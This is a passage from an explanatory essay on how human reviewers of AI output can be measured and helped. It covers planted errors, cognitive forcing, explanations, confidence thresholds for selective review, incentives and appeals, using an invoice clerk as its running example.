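| Clerk's correction rate falls from 40% to 20% | 98.05% | 95.05% |

A manager who sees only the first column has no way to know whether to thank the supplier or talk to the clerk.

Regular blind re-review can distinguish the two, but slowly. If the company checks 600 accepted fields a month and usually finds about 18 errors, chance alone will produce monthly counts from about 10 to 26. When the clerk's correction rate halves, the expected count rises only to about 24, so a single month may look normal. After four months the total would be about 98 errors instead of 72, which is more than chance would usually explain. Charting a running total as well as each month's result therefore helps to reveal the change.

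The company can detect a change in the clerk's catch rate much sooner by planting errors. If it plants 100 a month, she would normally catch about 40, and rarely fewer than 30, so a fall to 20 would stand out in the first month. The planted errors would raise the number she sees in 10,000 fields from 500 to 600, which probably won't change her behaviour much. If the software were 99 per cent accurate, they would double the number from 100 to 200, and she might become more alert.

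To check the software separately, the company can keep a fixed set of invoices with reference answers and run every new version on it. If the score on this set falls, the software has changed. If the score holds steady but blind re-review finds more software errors in current work, the invoices have probably changed, perhaps because a large supplier has a new layout. If the score and the software's error rate in current work are both steady but the clerk catches fewer planted errors, the problem is in the review. The company shouldn't count on its clerks to report a decline in the software, since few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed one even when it was severe.

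Reviewers' performance can also change within a single shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, describes a study of airport screeners whose performance, as measured by TIP, fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually moved to another task after about 20 minutes. An office can look for the same pattern if it logs the time of each approval and spreads planted errors evenly across the day. A clerk who catches 50 per cent of planted errors in the first hour and 30 per cent in the last would average about 40 per cent each month, so monthly figures alone would not show the decline.

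## Which changes to the review process help

A company whose clerk corrects only 40 per cent of the software's errors can change what she sees first, what the screen tells her, which fields reach her, or what depends on her getting them right. Many such changes make her more willing to reject right and wrong outputs alike. If p is the machine-alone accuracy, a change raises approved accuracy only when

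(1 − p) × rise in correction rate > p × rise in wrong-override rate

When software gets 95 per cent of fields right, correcting 19 more of every hundred wrong fields doesn't improve overall accuracy if the reviewer also introduces errors into one more of every hundred correct fields.

### Answering before seeing the machine's output

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people so that they have to think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of it with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient three times in four. One version made workers answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, a second made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only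 if they clicked a button. For comparison, some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the correction rate but hardly changed overall accuracy. Workers without AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so the averages imply that forcing lowered workers' accuracy on those questions from about 72 to 67 per cent. At these rates, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 79 per cent of the time. If workers had done as well as before when the AI was right, their overall accuracy would have risen by nearly five points. These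 estimates are rough because they are based on rounded averages.

Having people answer before they saw the AI's output worked no better than making them wait or click to see it, so the pause may matter more than having their own answer to compare. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

Professionals have shown smaller effects. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI that was 94 per cent accurate. Some saw its findings immediately, and others entered a provisional diagnosis first. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, radiologists who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66 per cent against 62), but less often when it was right (94 against 96). Overall they were 90 per cent accurate, compared with 91 per cent for the others. The study was too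 small to confirm differences of this size, but they fit the inequality, because two points lost on 94 per cent of the outputs outweigh four points gained on the other 6 per cent.

The extra step took no measurable time. It may have protected the radiologists from the AI's errors mainly by making them ignore the AI, since they changed only 5 per cent of the provisional diagnoses that disagreed with it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of simulated medical emergencies, found similarly little switching. In 34 cases, participants submitted a wrong answer after seeing a wrong recommendation. They had already chosen a wrong answer before the recommendation appeared in 26 of those cases, and switched to a wrong answer in only two.

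*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two orders of review, with either the AI or the clinician giving an opinion first, in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. Diagnostic accuracy was 85 per cent with the AI first and 82 per cent with the clinician first, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using conventional resources. Each case took 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the clinician first, according to *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News). The differences between the two orders in accuracy and time could both be due to chance. In both orders, the AI also wrote a comparison of the two opinions that pointed out where they disagreed, which may have helped more than the order did.

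Some trials, including the heart-sound experiment, found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of interruption in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. The assumptions group over-relied least and the changed-steps group most, but neither differed significantly from people who answered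 no questions. The assumptions group also gave the most accurate feedback in a simple comparison, but after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, its odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. Participants rated the combination of both sets of questions most helpful, but these ratings show only what they liked.

The positive result came from a setting with unusual room for improvement. The workers in Buçinca's study corrected only 8 per cent of errors without forcing, and their AI was wrong a quarter of the time. The radiologists had a better AI and already knew how to read an X-ray. Forcing also gives reviewers no new information, so it should help most when they can find the answer by looking again, as a clerk can when checking the amount on an invoice. Looking again won't tell someone whether a patient will become violent. The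 experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these explanations is right.

A less demanding change is to show reviewers the source before the AI's suggestion. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced shoppers more when shown before the reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. The study measured opinions of products, which have no right answer. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that patients stopped objecting to diagnostic AI if the doctor had made her own assessment first, but their trust doesn't mean the doctor's diagnosis was right.

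### Explanations

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Accepting more advice lowers both the correction rate and the wrong-override rate, so it can raise accuracy if the AI is much better than the person. In their experiments, explanations brought no clear gain in accuracy. People may accept more advice partly because an explanation makes a system look competent. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were.

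Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if the reader can use it to verify the answer. Suppose software judges a hotel review to be fake and highlights the words that most influenced it. The highlighting may describe the software's calculation perfectly, but it doesn't let the reader tell whether the review is fake. By contrast, if invoice software draws a box around the figure 1,450 on the PDF, a clerk can quickly see whether that is the total. On this view, more faithful descriptions of how a model works will not reduce over-reliance when nothing the model can show would let people verify its answer.

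Experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who treat over-reliance as a choice between the effort of checking and the benefit of being right, support the argument. On a hard maze, a person can trace a suggested route much faster than she can find one, but on an easy maze the suggestion saves her almost no time. Across five studies with 731 people, according to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing all of it worked better. The Default Assistant's quotations fit this account too, since they let law students check a date without searching the whole file.

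In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students had to find passages in a legal complaint and judge its quality. Each student saw AI highlights in the text, a one-sentence AI summary, both, or neither. Highlighting made them about 30 per cent faster with no loss on any measure of quality. Summaries alone made no difference, and the two together saved less time than highlighting alone. A highlight directs a reader to the source text, whereas a summary adds text to read and perhaps to check. But the students were not approving the AI's answers, so the experiment does not show whether highlighting raises the correction rate.

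Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test that is closer to review, in which two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut the time per document from 148 to 83 seconds, but highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary did not save time. The result is promising, but two reviewers are too few for a reliable estimate.

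Highlighting did not prevent over-reliance in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where tutors and lay people made decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who didn't, in every format tested, and highlighting had no notable effect on how often they made them. Highlighting can help a reader find a date, but it can't settle a question of judgement such as how a tutor should respond to a student.

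Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Both very technical and very simple explanations could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. More effort in verification was associated with less complacency, so Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt people to check for themselves. Their review left out conference papers and preprints, where computer scientists publish much of this research, and treated automation bias and complacency as the same thing.

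The wording of the output may matter as much as the explanation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. A flag leaves the choice of action to the person, which protects her from bad recommendations but could also deprive her of good ones.

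### Confidence scores and selective review

Showing the AI's confidence could direct the clerk to the fields most likely to be wrong, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was unsure, one version of the meal experiment showed workers how confident it was, and they did no better than workers who saw only the explanation. The veterinary radiologists, however, agreed with the AI more often when it was more confident, which helps only if the AI is more confident when it is right.

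In *selective review*, only outputs with a score below a chosen threshold go to a reviewer. The accuracy of the whole process is then

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted outputs) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewed outputs)

Raising the threshold sends more outputs to the reviewer and leaves fewer errors unseen. But the threshold can't catch an error with a high score. Suppose the software enters the subtotal from a clear scan instead of the total, and reports 99 per cent confidence because every digit was legible. To catch that error, the company would have to send the clerk everything with a score of 99 per cent or lower, which might be nearly every field. Shi and colleagues' attempts to choose between human and AI answers by confidence failed for a related reason, since none of their scores reliably identified who was right.

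*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review different AI systems would need to reach the same accuracy. The task was to audit patient records, for example to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen systems each gave a verdict and a percentage confidence on 750 cases. The study used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. The target was 76 per cent accuracy, and a system passed only if the lower end of its estimated range exceeded it.

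| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Estimated accuracy with review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Passed |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Passed |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Failed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Passed only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was a poorer guide to its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values across all the cases it audited, and no threshold met the target unless every case was reviewed. GLM-5.2 reached the target, but with too little margin to be sure of staying above it. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a company can't tell from a benchmark score how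 much review a system will need.

Thresholds also need a safety margin. When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that only just met a target on the first half of the cases, 46 per cent of them met it on the second half. When they aimed five points above the target, 95 per cent did. One reason is that the best threshold on one set of cases is best partly by chance.

Even Sonnet 5, which separated its errors from its correct verdicts relatively well, made many errors with high confidence. The figures imply that about 16 per cent of the verdicts above its threshold were wrong, so between 11 and 12 of every 100 cases would have had a wrong verdict that nobody reviewed.

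No clinician reviewed the cases, so all of the accuracy figures with review rest on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that 90 per cent of reviewed cases end up right. For the cases that Sonnet 5 would have sent to review, this means correcting roughly four-fifths of its errors without changing any right verdicts to wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues also calculated the weakest reviewing that would still meet the target. For Sonnet 5, 68 per cent of reviewed cases would have to end up right, which means correcting about 40 per cent of its errors with no wrong overrides. Dissanayake's programmers achieved a correction rate close to this on silent defects, so the lower target looks more attainable than the estimated 85.6 per cent.

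If reviewed cases are 90 per cent accurate, as assumed, and cases accepted without review are less accurate, no threshold can raise the accuracy of the whole process above 90 per cent. To meet a target of 85 per cent with the safety margin, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of cases to review. A company in that position would gain more from better reviewers or better software than from adjusting the threshold.

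### Incentives, accountability and training

Paying people for accuracy can make them more critical of AI advice. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), it raised the share of right answers among people who saw AI advice, apparently because they overrode it more often, but had no meaningful effect among people who saw none. The advice also made people less willing to admit that they didn't know, and payment did not undo this. The small bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment made no clear difference. If a bonus works by encouraging people to override, it will help most where the advice is often wrong and could lower accuracy where the software is very accurate.

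Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a later flight-simulator study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Those who were accountable for other things, such as their response times, did not make fewer errors. Similarly, holding a clerk accountable for invoices processed per hour probably won't help her catch more errors.

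Being judged can also make people rely on AI too little. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who worried about how they would look rejected AI recommendations for their own worse answers, even though their image had no effect on their pay. They spent no more time on those decisions, so they were not checking more carefully. A clerk whose manager treats corrections as a sign of diligence has a similar reason to change correct fields. Scoring her on a random sample of approved fields, including those she left unchanged, would avoid rewarding needless edits.

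Dissanayake's study gives some support for training on known errors. Programmers corrected more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may also have helped. A warning is cheaper than training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that describing the AI's error rate as a risk of error reduced the AI's influence more than describing it as accuracy, although "5 per cent wrong" and "95 per cent right" mean the same thing. Such a warning is useful against a biased system, but a general one doesn't tell the clerk which outputs are wrong, so she may trust the right ones less too.

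Teaching people about thinking errors in general has had mixed results in medicine, even without AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about such errors made fewer wrong diagnoses in written cases designed to provoke the errors. In another study, training medical students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors. Showing invoice clerks the software's actual mistakes, such as entering the subtotal instead of the total, would probably be more useful because they would then know where to look.

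### Smaller workloads and second readers

The main evidence for limiting workload is that performance declines during a session, as it did for Anthropic's testers. This makes a limit plausible but doesn't show that people would recover after a break. A company could test this by randomly assigning clerks to shorter or longer batches and planting the same errors in both. It would also need to count the extra staff time, since halving each clerk's batch without hiring anyone leaves half the fields unread.

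A second reader is most useful if she works without seeing the first reader's answer. Independent coding and double entry both work this way, but they nearly double the labour. Letting reviewers ask for a second opinion only when they feel unsure saves money but misses the errors that they and the AI both make. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who saw the AI's findings immediately said they would consult a colleague about 11 per cent of the findings that they had identified and the AI had not, but only 1 per cent of those that both had identified. If the AI has persuaded a radiologist of something false, she sees no disagreement and has little reason to ask. Sending a second reader a random sample of the cases where reviewer and AI agree would catch a few of these errors and show how common they are.

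Software can also serve as the second reader, but the people it helps most may also be the most easily misled by it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, notes that junior doctors gained most from correct AI advice in one experiment and were most susceptible to incorrect advice in another. A hospital that gives the software only to junior staff should therefore test them separately, because an average across all staff could hide a large gain, a large loss, or both.

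### Removing the reviewer

If review lowers accuracy, the simplest improvement is to stop reviewing. When the software is 99 per cent accurate, for example, the invoice clerk spoils more fields than she fixes, so the company is paying her to review every field and getting less accurate results. She could instead work on the invoices where the software does badly.

Some clinics already use AI without a doctor reviewing each result. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* tested software that examines the eyes of people with diabetes and gives a diagnosis by itself. The researchers randomly assigned 105 clinic days to run with or without the software, and specialists completed more appointments per hour on the days with it. The trial's result is about productivity, so the case for leaving out the doctor also depends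 on separate evidence that the software is accurate. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*, describes a similar division of labour in which AI alone handles routine cases, such as normal chest X-rays, and doctors concentrate on complex or unusual ones.

An organisation can make somebody responsible for decisions without reviewing every case, by naming a manager who sets the threshold, answers for the results, and has the authority to stop the software. A caseworker who signs a refusal can give her reasons, and her employer can correct or discipline her. But her signature is a poor safeguard if she had ten seconds per case and no practical way to find the error. Green's criticism of oversight policies then applies, because the caseworker's approval makes the system look safer than it is, and she may take the blame for choices her managers made about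 software and staffing.

The right to appeal is a stronger reason to keep people involved. A benefit claimant may know that her file still lists a job she lost in March, which a reviewer could not learn from the file alone. Where European data protection law permits significant decisions without human involvement, it often gives people the right to contest the outcome and have a human intervene. An organisation may therefore have to keep the reviewer even if the software is more accurate.

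A reviewer who lowers accuracy when she checks every decision can raise it when she checks only appeals, because errors are much more common among appeals. Suppose the 99 per cent software makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and 200 people appeal, 60 of whom received a wrong decision. If the clerk corrects 40 per cent of errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of right decisions, as before, she would fix 24 errors and introduce one or two. She would probably do better, since each person who appeals gives her a reason to look and perhaps new evidence.

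However, appeals can help only the people who make them. In this example, 40 errors affect people who never appeal, and in the Los Angeles debt cases only 6 per cent of defendants responded. An organisation that stops reviewing every decision therefore needs blind re-review of a random sample, to find errors that nobody contests and to notice if the software gets worse.
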